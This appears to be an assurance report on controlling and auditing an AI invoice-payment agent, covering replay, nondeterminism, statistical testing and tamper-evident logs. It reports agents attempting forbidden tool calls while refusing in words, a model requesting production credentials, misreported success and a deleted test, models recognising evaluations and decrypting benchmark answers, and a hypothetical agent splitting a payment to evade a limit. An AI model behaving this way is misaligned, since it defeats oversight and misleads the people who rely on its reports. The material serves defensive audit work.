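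| Result on 150 cases | Gemma 4 31B | Each deterministic engine |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the annotators | 146 | 120 |
| Allowed a case that needed review or denial | 0 | 0 |
| Sent to review a case the annotators would allow | 1 | 30 |
| Sent to review a case the annotators would deny | 3 | 0 |

The three engines' lower score reflects the caution of the people who wrote the policy. The researchers' own draft labels had also marked 30 of the annotators' "allow" cases for review. The engines had equivalent policies and carried them out faithfully, so a better engine would not have raised the score. The result does not by itself show that a company should let a language model make these decisions.

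Because of that caution, the engines sent a person 30 of the 80 cases (37.5%) that the annotators would have allowed. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that reviewers who get too many trivial cases may start approving them mechanically or find a way around the control.

Gemma would have spared reviewers nearly all of that work. But its 146 correct answers come from one run, and the model may answer differently next time. Gemma wrongly allowed none of the 70 cases that needed review or denial, but with so few cases, its true error rate on them could still be about 4%. The annotators agreed perfectly, which suggests that the scenarios were fairly clear, and Gemma might do worse on harder ones.

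The deterministic engine is the better choice for the payment limit because the company can correct its rule where it is too strict. The committee can read the 30 disputed cases and approve a narrower rule, and an auditor can then run all 150 cases again to confirm that only the intended decisions changed. A language model could help find the cases where the rule is too strict, as long as the engine still makes the decision.

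### When a replay has to match

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, state conditions under which a replay must reproduce a whole run of an agent. They describe a run as a triple $(C, T, R)$. The contract $C$ sets out what the agent may do and when. The trace $T$ is the signed record of events, in order. The replay context $R$ holds the versions, settings, random seeds and outside inputs that affected the run. Their theorem is that replaying $(C, T, R)$ gives the same final result and the same lasting changes to stored data if three conditions hold:

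- The record is well formed and passes their validity checks, so that, for example, every action has a matching authorisation and nobody has reordered the events.
- The program that performs the replay is deterministic.
- Each step declares everything it depends on.

The replay starts from the same state as the original run. If the state before an event and the event's inputs are the same in both runs, a deterministic program must produce the same state after the event. Applying this to each event in turn proves the theorem.

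The condition about declared dependencies is the hardest to meet. Suppose the control converts invoices into pounds using a live exchange rate, and nobody stores the rate. On the day of payment, an invoice for €11,600 converts at 0.86 to £9,976, and the control allows it. At the audit the rate is 0.87, so the same invoice converts to £10,092, and the control refers it. The code and rules have not changed, and every check on the record passes. Rhodes and Kang show that no check of the trace alone can find an undeclared input like this. An auditor can detect many such inputs by running the replay on a computer with no network connection, where a program that needs a live rate will fail.

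A hosted model, which runs on its vendor's servers, is the same kind of dependency. The company cannot store the model, so it has to store all the model's outputs and use them as inputs to the replay. The replay can then show what the harness and the control did with a given tool call, but not that the model would make that call again.

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle to replay. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the compressed trace of a typical eight-event run takes about 1.1 kilobytes. They estimate that stored documents and tool results could make this 10 to 100 times larger. At the upper end, 10,000 runs a day would need roughly 33 gigabytes a month. They have not yet measured how well replay works on month-old records, and an annual audit would need much older ones.

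### Stored results and fresh answers

Some kinds of replay run a model again, while others only return its earlier output. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes three replay modes for an agent that diagnoses computer faults. "Narrate" steps through the record and runs nothing. "Mock" runs a model again but gives it the stored tool results. "Live" repeats the original plan on the real systems, which may have changed.

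In Vispute and Kadam's example, clients could not connect to a database. The agent ruled out a naming problem, found that one of three machines was not accepting connections, changed its plan, and traced the fault to a lack of memory. A mock replay gives a newer model the same tool results and compares its conclusions with the original ones at each step. Vispute and Kadam plan to do this for 50 past incidents but have not reported results.

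Mock replay can stop early when the new model requests something the old one did not, because there is no stored result to return. The replays that finish are mostly those in which the new model behaved like the old one, so their agreement rate overstates how similar the two are. The invoice company should count every replay that stops early as a disagreement.

The names of replay modes are unreliable. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for agents with five modes. Its "mocked" replay normally returns stored *model* responses as well as stored tool results, so it tests the surrounding software but not a new model. It stops with an error if the software makes a call that has no stored response or leaves a stored response unused. An optional setting makes it continue after such errors, and some model calls can then go to the real provider. The "exact" mode runs nothing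 and only reports whether a run has the fixed settings and seeds that exact repetition would need. An auditor should therefore ask which parts of a replay ran afresh and which came from storage.

A replay also has to return each stored result to the step that produced it. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) identifies each step by its input and the steps that led to it. Suppose the invoice agent looks up a supplier's total, pays £6,000 and looks up the total again. The two lookups have identical arguments but should return different amounts. In the researchers' tests, a simpler system that matched steps by their arguments alone reused a result at the wrong step 930 times. Pollard's strict mode made no outside calls in 155 replays and rejected all 60 stored results that the researchers had altered.

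Syed and Silaghi also ran tests with hosted models. They note that others can audit every total they report, but that running the hosted tests again would be a new random experiment. The same is true for the invoice company. Suppose management reports that the agent followed the rule about changed bank details in 291 of 300 tests. An auditor with the 300 recordings can count again and must get 291. Another 300 tests might give 287 or 294, and neither would show that the report was wrong. If management keeps only the total, the auditor can't check it.

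Rerunning a test may also be impossible. In the Pollard tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed a preliminary check but was unavailable when two of the trials began. By the time of an annual audit, a vendor may have withdrawn the model.

### Why a model can answer differently at temperature zero

Companies often try to make a model's output repeatable by setting its temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each fragment of text. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable fragment, so the same input should give the same output.

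In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which an open model answered one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said he was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

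The cause is a combination of rounding and server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't control. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the probabilities the model calculates. If two fragments are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first. Each later fragment depends on the earlier ones, so the answers then diverge.

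*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured probabilities on several kinds of chip and found that those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed. So an amount printed clearly on an invoice will probably come out the same every time, but a choice between two suppliers with similar names may not.

Customers can't set the temperature for many current models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejects the setting and that DeepSeek's R1 accepts it but ignores it. According to OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models, Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports the setting, and a request sent through OpenRouter with a temperature succeeds as if none had been included. A temperature of zero listed in a configuration record may therefore have no effect. *GYROval* (2026) points out that even where the setting works, hosted services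 don't guarantee identical answers, and quotes Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can make the model's answers more repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. The company would also have to keep the same hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips can change a model's answers.

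Making a model's output repeatable may be worth the effort for investigating incidents, but it adds little to the safety argument, because a repeatable model can still pay the same wrong supplier every time.

Agents vary more than single answers do, because each step affects the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, had six models attempt each of 19 office tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between attempts was 0.87 for the order of tool calls and 0.69 for their arguments. The final messages were identical in under 5% of comparisons. Differences in arguments did not predict failure in these tasks, often because they were trivial, such as a capital letter in a name. That finding may not carry over to payments, where the arguments include the amount and the account number. The models tested are also old by now.

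Success rates over many tasks are steadier than individual runs. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that when an evaluation was repeated three times from start to finish, the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When a model scored the same recordings three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. The invoice company can avoid this variation in scoring by having a program check which account received the money.

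### Whether the running code is the reviewed code

A historical replay is only useful if the auditor restores the program that ran. Reviewers read source code, but a server runs a program that a build system produces from it, and someone could alter the program in between.

A signed build record links source code to the program built from it. The build system records the source version and the hash of the resulting program, then signs the record with a key that the engineers do not hold. Widely used tools for this include in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. If the reviewers approved source version 212, the auditor can check that the signed record links version 212 to a program hash, and that the platform that starts the company's programs logged the same hash on the day of the payment. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder provides this last link by storing the hash of the container image with each run.

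The signature gives little assurance if an attacker controls the build system. A reproducible build defends against this. Engineers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the current time and folder names, and fix the version of every tool. Anyone who builds the program from the same source should then get an identical file with the same hash. Internal audit could build the program on its own computer and compare the result with the program on the live server, without trusting the company's build system.

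A matching program hash does not show that settings stored outside the program are unchanged. If the limit was in a separate settings file, the program's hash would have stayed the same when the engineer raised the limit to £50,000 on the live server during a backlog. The company should therefore put the limit in the policy and have the engine log, with each decision, a hash of the policy it has loaded. A replay with the approved £10,000 policy would then fail at the first step, because the hashes would differ.

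### An audit of one March payment

Suppose an auditor visits the invoice company in May 2027 and chooses one payment from March. The gateway's log has this entry, with the hashes shortened:

```
payment             £3,900 to a packaging supplier
time of decision    17 March 2027, 10:42:07
recent total        £5,800
supplier on books   yes
rules               version 3, hash 7c1e
control program     hash b94f
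decision            allow
```

The audit then has five steps:

1. The auditor picks the payment from the bank statement, since the log may be incomplete.
2. The auditor takes version 3 of the rules and the control program from the archive and calculates their hashes. They match the log entry and also configuration 14, which the committee approved.
3. On a computer with no network connection, the auditor gives the control the stored inputs and the original time.
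4. The control adds £5,800 and £3,900, gets £9,700 and allows the payment. The decision and the rule behind it match the log.
5. The auditor checks the stored inputs against the bank statement, which shows another payment to the same supplier. The agent had requested £2,400 one minute earlier, and the bank had not yet confirmed it.

The supplier's total should have been £8,200. The new payment raised that to £12,100, so the control should have referred the payment to a second person. The replay matched perfectly even though the company had broken its rule. An auditor who stopped after the fourth step would have reported that the control worked.

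To find the cause, the auditor reruns the totals program on the ledger as it stood at 10:42:07. The program returns £5,800 again because it counts a payment only after the bank has confirmed it. The auditor can run this test only if the ledger keeps the time of every entry. If the accounting system replaces "pending" with "paid" and keeps no history, nobody can restore the data the program used.

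An engineer then corrects the program, and the auditor reruns every March decision from the ledger with the corrected version. The board has since changed the period to 90 days, but the auditor keeps the 30-day rule so that only the correction can change an outcome. The resulting decision diff lists every payment that should have gone to a second person.

None of these steps involves asking the model anything. If the auditor also wants to know whether the agent should have requested the payment, the invoice and the stored tool call are better evidence than the agent's own account. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. Software outside the agent should therefore record the tool calls, and the company has to protect that record from later changes.

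The table sorts the company's evidence by how closely an auditor can repeat it.

| Artefact | Repeatable? | What the auditor should find |
|---|---|---|
| Control decision on stored inputs, rules and time | Exactly | The same decision and the same rule behind it |
| Table of approved payment examples | Exactly | The approved decision in every row |
| Solver's check of a policy | Exactly, with the same versions and enough time | The same verdict, though perhaps a different counterexample |
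| Control program built from reviewed source | Exactly, if the build is reproducible | The same hash |
| Totals calculated from stored test recordings | Exactly, if a program does the scoring | The same totals |
| Output of an open model on the company's own machines | Exactly, with deterministic software and the same hardware | The same text |
| Hosted model's rate of compliance with a written rule | Statistically | A similar rate |
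| Model rerun on recorded tool results | Statistically | A similar share of matching requests |
| Scores that another model gives to recordings | Statistically | A similar average |
| One particular answer from a hosted model | Not repeatable | A stored copy to read |
| Any run of a model that the vendor has withdrawn | Not repeatable | Stored recordings only |
| Task repeated on live systems | Not repeatable | A new result under new conditions |
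| Second person's approval | Not repeatable | A record of who approved, when, and what they saw |

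## Statistical tests of how the agent behaves

No solver can prove that the model will match each invoice to the right supplier or detect one that the company has already paid, but the company can run many tests and calculate which failure rates the results rule out. It needs this evidence for "tolerable remainder", the claim that wrong payments within the limit cost less than £20,000 in the quarter.

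### The rule of three

Suppose the agent processes $n$ test invoices without a mistake. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so:

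$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 1%. An agent with a higher error rate would have made at least one mistake in those trials more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 1%.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. For 95% confidence, a single failure among the $n$ trials raises the 3 to about 4.7. If an engineer then repairs the fault, the company has to start counting again, because the earlier results came from a different version of the agent.

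The rule also helps a committee interpret published figures. OpenAI reports a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A committee that sees 0% should ask how many cases were tested, because no failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, and no failures in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01%.

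### From one payment to a whole quarter

A limit of 1 in 10,000 per payment therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports about 17,500 short agent tests run for roughly $120. At that price, 30,000 would cost about $200.

A limit for the whole quarter is much harder to establish. Suppose the invoice agent makes 50,000 payments a quarter and the committee wants the figure from the RobotCorp case, a 1 in 10,000 chance of any serious failure in three months. When failures are rare, the chance of at least one is roughly the number of payments multiplied by the failure rate. The limit for each payment is then:

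$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \div 50{,}000 = 2 \text{ in a billion}$$

By the rule of three, the company would need 1.5 billion trials without a failure. The main obstacle is that the agent would take 7,500 years to make that many real payments, so nearly all the test invoices would have to be artificial. The trials would also cost about $10 million. Even the company's own target of 1 in 1,000 for the quarter would require 150 million trials.

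Tests of the model therefore can't support the claim about payments above £10,000. The committee should look for that support in the analysis of the coded control, which refers a payment of £14,200 however often the model requests one, and in the evidence that no other route to the bank exists.

Tests are more useful for frequent, small losses. Suppose an ordinary wrong payment costs £400. After 20,000 trials with no wrong payments, the 99% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 2.3 in 10,000. At that rate, a quarter with 50,000 payments would have about 12 wrong ones, costing just under £5,000 in total. A bad quarter could have twice as many and still cost less than £10,000.

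Fraud doesn't fit this calculation, because three payments of £9,800 to a fraudster would exceed the £20,000. The company can limit the damage in code. For example, the control could let the agent pay at most £10,000 a quarter, across all suppliers, on invoices that have no matching purchase order or that name a new bank account, and send the rest to a person. However badly the model behaved, the agent's payments on such invoices could then cost the company at most £10,000 a quarter, and the tests would have to cover only ordinary mistakes.

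### Conditions that payment tests rarely meet

The rule of three applies to independent trials, drawn from the same mix of cases as the real work and scored without error.

Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recordings of an agent that handled customers' problems for a simulated phone company. The agent never broke the rule that a message may contain at most one tool call. If the recordings were independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.66%. But they came from 114 tasks, each attempted four times, and an agent that gets a task right once is likely to get it right again. Huang therefore treats the tasks as the trials, which raises the limit to 2.6%. If the invoice company generated 30,000 invoices from 60 templates, the tests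 might count as only 60 trials, and the limit would be about 5% instead of 0.01%.

Graders also make mistakes. If a grader catches a fraction $d$ of failures, a trial looks clean with probability $1-dp$, and the limit rises to $3/(dn)$. A grader that catches 70% of failures raises a limit of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 7,000, which is tolerable. But if a grader always misses one type of failure, the tests give no limit for that type, however many the company runs.

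A reviewer tired of checking false alarms may dismiss a real one. Cartagena and Teixeira's program for detecting forbidden tool calls flagged 3.8% of runs in which the user had asked only for permitted data. At that rate, 30,000 trials would produce over 1,100 false alarms. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum author peralice (2026) describes nearly dismissing real alarms about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. After skimming the flagged runs, peralice suspected bugs in the graders, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

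The company should also test each dangerous type of invoice separately, because a clean result on ordinary invoices gives no information about the dangerous ones. If one real invoice in 5,000 contains a planted instruction, the agent will process about ten such invoices a quarter. With 300 clean trials on planted instructions, the limit for that type is 1%, which would mean at most one successful attack every ten quarters on average.

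Even this limit fails if fraudsters adapt. Suppose one wording in a million deceives the agent. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but a fraudster with access to the same model can try wordings in private and send the company only one that works. The agent's failure rate on that invoice may be close to 100%, and the fraudster can reuse the wording. Under Huang's method, results from an attack test therefore count only for the attacks in that test, not for the agent's ordinary work. Attack tests are worth running because they find weaknesses, but a clean result gives no upper limit on what the next attacker can achieve.

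### Testing the whole sequence of actions

An agent may pay the right supplier the right amount without checking whether the company had already paid the invoice. It will pass a test that checks only the payment, but it will pay again when a duplicate invoice arrives. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, treats such a result as a false positive and recommends testing the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of steps it took.

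*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) identifies five assumptions of ordinary software testing that hold less well for agents: that a repeated test gives the same result, that tests of the parts support claims about the whole, that engineers can write requirements as exact inputs and outputs, that test conditions can stand in for real ones, and that correctness established before release lasts. The paper also classifies 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. The largest group, 105 papers, concerns behaviour, and only 14 papers concern whether results stay valid over time. A committee should therefore expect to find more methods for testing an agent before release than for knowing when the results are no longer valid, although these counts measure the amount of research and not its quality.

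Huang's study shows how much a test of outcomes can miss. He applied four kinds of check to the 456 phone company recordings, one after another.

| Check added | What it examines | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scorer | Whether the task ended as required | 231 |
| Written rules | The complete log | 391 |
| Support for decisions | Whether facts the agent had read justified certain actions | 401 |
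| Early-warning program | The log up to each point | 407 |

One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after it has read that the line's contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30 of them. The scorer passed 22 of those 30. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that there was plenty left. It then charged the customer $2 for another gigabyte. This broke no written rule, and only a check on the reasons for the agent's decision could identify the fault.

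The total of 407 overstates the number of proven failures. The early-warning program learned to predict the scorer's verdicts, and the scorer passed all six runs that only this program flagged. Some of the rules also depend on facts about the fault that the agent could not see. The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The gap between outcome and conduct is the more lasting result. Huang proves that a limit on bad outcomes gives no useful limit on broken rules unless someone also measures how often the scorer passes runs that broke a rule. Running more tests with the same scorer would not replace that measurement.

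Nor does Huang treat the 49 unflagged runs as compliant, since they may contain failures that none of the four checks covers.

Huang's method also requires a separate argument that evidence from one deployment transfers to another. A deployment consists of the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the users. Changing any of these creates a new deployment, even if the change only adds a control. When Huang replayed the 30 forbidden restorations through a gate that blocks them, the gate rejected every one. This supports an exact claim about the agent with the gate, provided every such call goes through it. But the recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal, so they provide no evidence about the rest of its behaviour with the gate in place.

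A company should repeat all its tests after any change to the prompt, even a corrected spelling mistake, because small changes of wording have had large effects on compliance in other experiments and 20,000 automated tests are cheap to run. The invoice company should run its tests with the gateway switched on and present the results as evidence for configuration 14 only.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

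A test report may show that an agent declined thousands of improper requests. Cartagena and Teixeira examined whether an agent that declines a request also refrains from the action. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including finance, employment and medicines. Each field had seven forbidden requests, five of which used a known trick for getting around a model's restrictions. The researchers varied the system prompt, the phrasing of the request and the enforcement of controls, and collected 17,420 usable results in February 2026. Ordinary code decided whether a tool call was forbidden.

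The table gives the percentage of forbidden requests after which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety instructions | Prompt that encourages tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

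All six models sometimes attempted the forbidden action and then refused it in their final message. Even with safety instructions, this happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing 266 times, 211 of them after a forbidden call. Some models may have recognised the problem only after making the call, which would be too late to stop a payment.

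Claude's lead is smaller than it looks because, with the neutral prompt, it called no tools in 74% of runs, and those runs count as safe. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An invoice agent that refers everything to a person would get a perfect safety score, so the company should report how much work the agent completed as well as how often it failed.

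Enforcing the controls reduced the amount of personal data that reached the models' replies. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 percentage points. In one run, Claude identified the request as an attempt to manipulate it, reasoned that the tools had their own access controls, and requested four sets of production credentials. The controls blocked the requests. An agent that relies on controls to stop it will do harm wherever the company has failed to install one.

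These models are several versions old. Newer ones may do better, but their written reports can still differ from their actions. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. The invoice company should therefore score its tests from the tool calls the gateway records, and treat the agent's messages as a separate result.

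### Agents that recognise a test

All these methods use behaviour in tests to predict behaviour in deployment. The prediction is less reliable if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model searching the web for hard-to-find facts recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a main finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in November: GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he reads equal scores as a sign that alignment has worsened. Transformer reported that the safety organisation Apollo Research had already concluded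 that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI accepts, in a clarification to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A model can recognise a test without changing what it does in it. cheema (2026) makes this distinction about Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

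Experiments on this question have had mixed results. In one, peralice added a line at the start of the prompt telling the model that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

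*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made a significant difference, and correct and incorrect explanations moved its results in opposite directions. This may account for part of peralice's result, since that line also revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour.

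No standard adjustment can correct for the effect, because its size and direction vary between models. In an unfavourable case, the agent might recognise 90% of the test invoices and make no mistakes on those. Only the other 10% would resemble real work, so 30,000 clean trials would count as 3,000 and the limit would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognised every test, no number of trials would give a limit. Nobody can reliably measure the share of tests an agent recognises from its text, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

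The coded control doesn't have this weakness, since it compares the amount with the limit in the same way during a test and on a working day. For the model's own decisions, the company can make the test as close to real work as possible. For one quarter, the agent could process live invoices while the gateway recorded each requested payment and returned a realistic confirmation, and staff made the actual payments. If the agent made no mistakes on 50,000 invoices, the upper limit on its rate of ordinary mistakes would be 6 in 100,000, provided the invoices were varied enough to count as independent trials. Staff would also have to add realistic fraudulent invoices, because one quarter might contain very few.

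## Records and incidents from agents in use

Once the invoice agent is in use, its log becomes evidence too. The log covers real invoices, so there is no concern that the agent behaved differently because it recognised a test. But an auditor can use the log only if it contains enough information to judge each payment.

### What an auditor needs from a log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can defend a verdict on an agent's action. The table applies them to a £14,200 payment that needs a second person's approval.

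| Condition | Auditor's question | What the log needs for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The amount, supplier, account number and bank's reply, and not only "payment tool called" |
| Coverage of the lifecycle | In what context? | Earlier refusals, retries and the approval step |
| Checkable policy | Did it comply? | The version of the rule, and every fact the rule depends on |
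| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The employee who submitted the invoice, the agent's configuration and the approver |
| Intact evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | Protection against later changes |

Companies can easily overlook the lifecycle of a request, including requests that don't lead to a payment. Suppose the agent requests £14,200, the control refers the payment for review, and the agent then requests two payments of £7,100 instead. The company's original control would allow both. A log of completed payments would show only two ordinary payments, but a log that includes the first request would show the agent getting around the limit. Nian and colleagues concede that when a step is missing from a log, an auditor can't always tell whether it never happened or wasn't recorded. Numbering the requests in sequence would help, because a lost record would leave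 a gap.

### One missing field

Suppose the log has this entry for the payment:

```
invoice          £14,200, from a haulage company
submitted by     employee 31
requested by     invoice agent, configuration 14
rules            version 3, hash 7c1e
decision         refer to a second person
approval         granted 9 February 2027, 16:05, by role "approver"
payment sent     9 February 2027, 16:06
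```

The log identifies the approver only by role, and three employees hold that role, including employee 31. The company followed its rule if either of the other two approved the payment, but broke it if employee 31 did, because then nobody else checked the invoice. An auditor can't tell from the log which happened.

Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a verdict, alongside "comply" and "violate". They prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, no one can decide from the log whether the agent complied. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help, because every approval recorded without a name would be undecidable too. The auditor could ask the three employees what they remember, but that is much weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

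The committee should ask how many payments complied, how many broke the rule and how many nobody can judge. In this case the counts are 236, 0 and 4. If the auditors reported only the number of violations, the committee would hear "none" and could not tell this result from one in which all 240 payments complied.

### Chaining the records together

A complete log is still weak evidence if someone can edit it afterwards. A common defence is a hash chain, in which each record carries a hash, a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash.

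In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each record's code is calculated by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the new payment in pounds, and keeping the last three digits. The first record uses 0 as the previous code. Suppose the second of three payments was £14,275, and someone wants the record to show £9,950 to hide a missing approval.

| Record | Payment | Original code | Code if record 2 is £9,950 |
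|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £3,914 | 914 | 914 |
| 2 | £14,275 | 673 | 348 |
| 3 | £2,408 | 119 | 844 |

If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who recalculates the second code gets 348, but the log contains 673. If the forger also replaces 673 with 348, the third code no longer matches. But a forger who controls the whole log can replace that too, producing a consistent chain that ends in 844.

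An auditor can detect the forgery only with a copy of the original log's latest code, 119, kept somewhere the forger can't reach. The gateway could send the latest code to internal audit every hour. Anyone who later rewrote an older record would then produce a chain that didn't match internal audit's copy. Records made since the last copy could still be changed without detection, so the company has to choose how much time to allow between copies. The copy also lets an auditor detect whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log, which otherwise leaves a valid chain.

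Real systems use hashes, which are much longer than these three-digit codes. Some also sign the records, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the company's system. But someone who has the signing key can still forge records. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run and writes signed, chained records, added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds to each call.

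A chain protects a record only from the moment someone writes it. If the gateway records the wrong supplier, the chain preserves the mistake.

### Records that only look sufficient

An auditor who accepts a log because it exists, has the right format or carries a signature may miss gaps in the evidence. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) measured how often checks of this sort overclaim, meaning that they accept a record as sufficient although some necessary fact is missing, incomplete or contradictory. Its 64 synthetic cases each concern one decision by an agent, and they cover eight kinds of record, each in one complete and seven degraded conditions.

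The table shows which degraded records each of three simple checks wrongly accepted. In each condition, each check was wrong about either all eight records or none.

| Condition of the record | "There is a trace" | "The format is valid" | "There is a ledger entry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | | | |
| Authorisation removed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Policy removed | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Identities contradict each other | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
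| Model and prompt versions removed | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Only the final action kept | Wrong | Wrong | |
| Links between steps removed | Wrong | | Wrong |
| Only later documents kept | | Wrong | |
| **Overclaim rate** | **75%** | **75%** | **50%** |

Accepting every record would give an overclaim rate of 87.5%, so checking that a trace exists is only slightly better than not checking. The ledger results apply to hash chains because signed and chained records count as ledger entries. Such an entry can be intact without recording who authorised the action.

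Two stricter checks, one requiring four kinds of document and the other applying detailed rules for each kind of record, never overclaimed. Solozobov's own scorer, which examines each fact separately, didn't overclaim either, but it classified only 56% of the facts correctly. A check that rejected everything would also never overclaim, so the overclaim rate means little without the share of good records a check accepts. All three checks accepted the eight complete records.

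Solozobov chose the mix of degraded records and generated the correct answers by rule, so the 75% doesn't estimate how often real auditors go wrong. Internal audit could easily borrow the method by taking the complete record of one payment, deleting a different field from each of several copies, and seeing which copies still pass the company's audit checklist.

### Approvals that go out of date

A log can also contain a genuine approval that no longer applies. Suppose a second person approves the £14,200 payment on Monday, the supplier's account number changes on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the agent sends the money to the new account, which the approver never agreed to pay.

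Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, describe a controller for this problem. It separates the approval, which is a person's recorded decision, from the allowance, which is current permission to act. The controller works in four steps:

1. It stores the facts and rules behind the decision along with the allowance.
2. If the log later shows a change to any of them, it cancels the allowance.
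3. It then decides again on the current facts, and may refer the case to a person.
4. Just before the payment goes out, the payment software checks that the allowance is still valid.

A cancelled allowance stays cancelled even if the old account number returns.

The researchers replayed 42 invented cases through the controller. Later events invalidated 15 approvals. A simpler system that checked each action only once let all 15 actions go ahead. The controller stopped 14 of them and called for compensation for the other, because the facts changed after that action had gone out. The controller also referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to people, compared with 5 for the simpler system.

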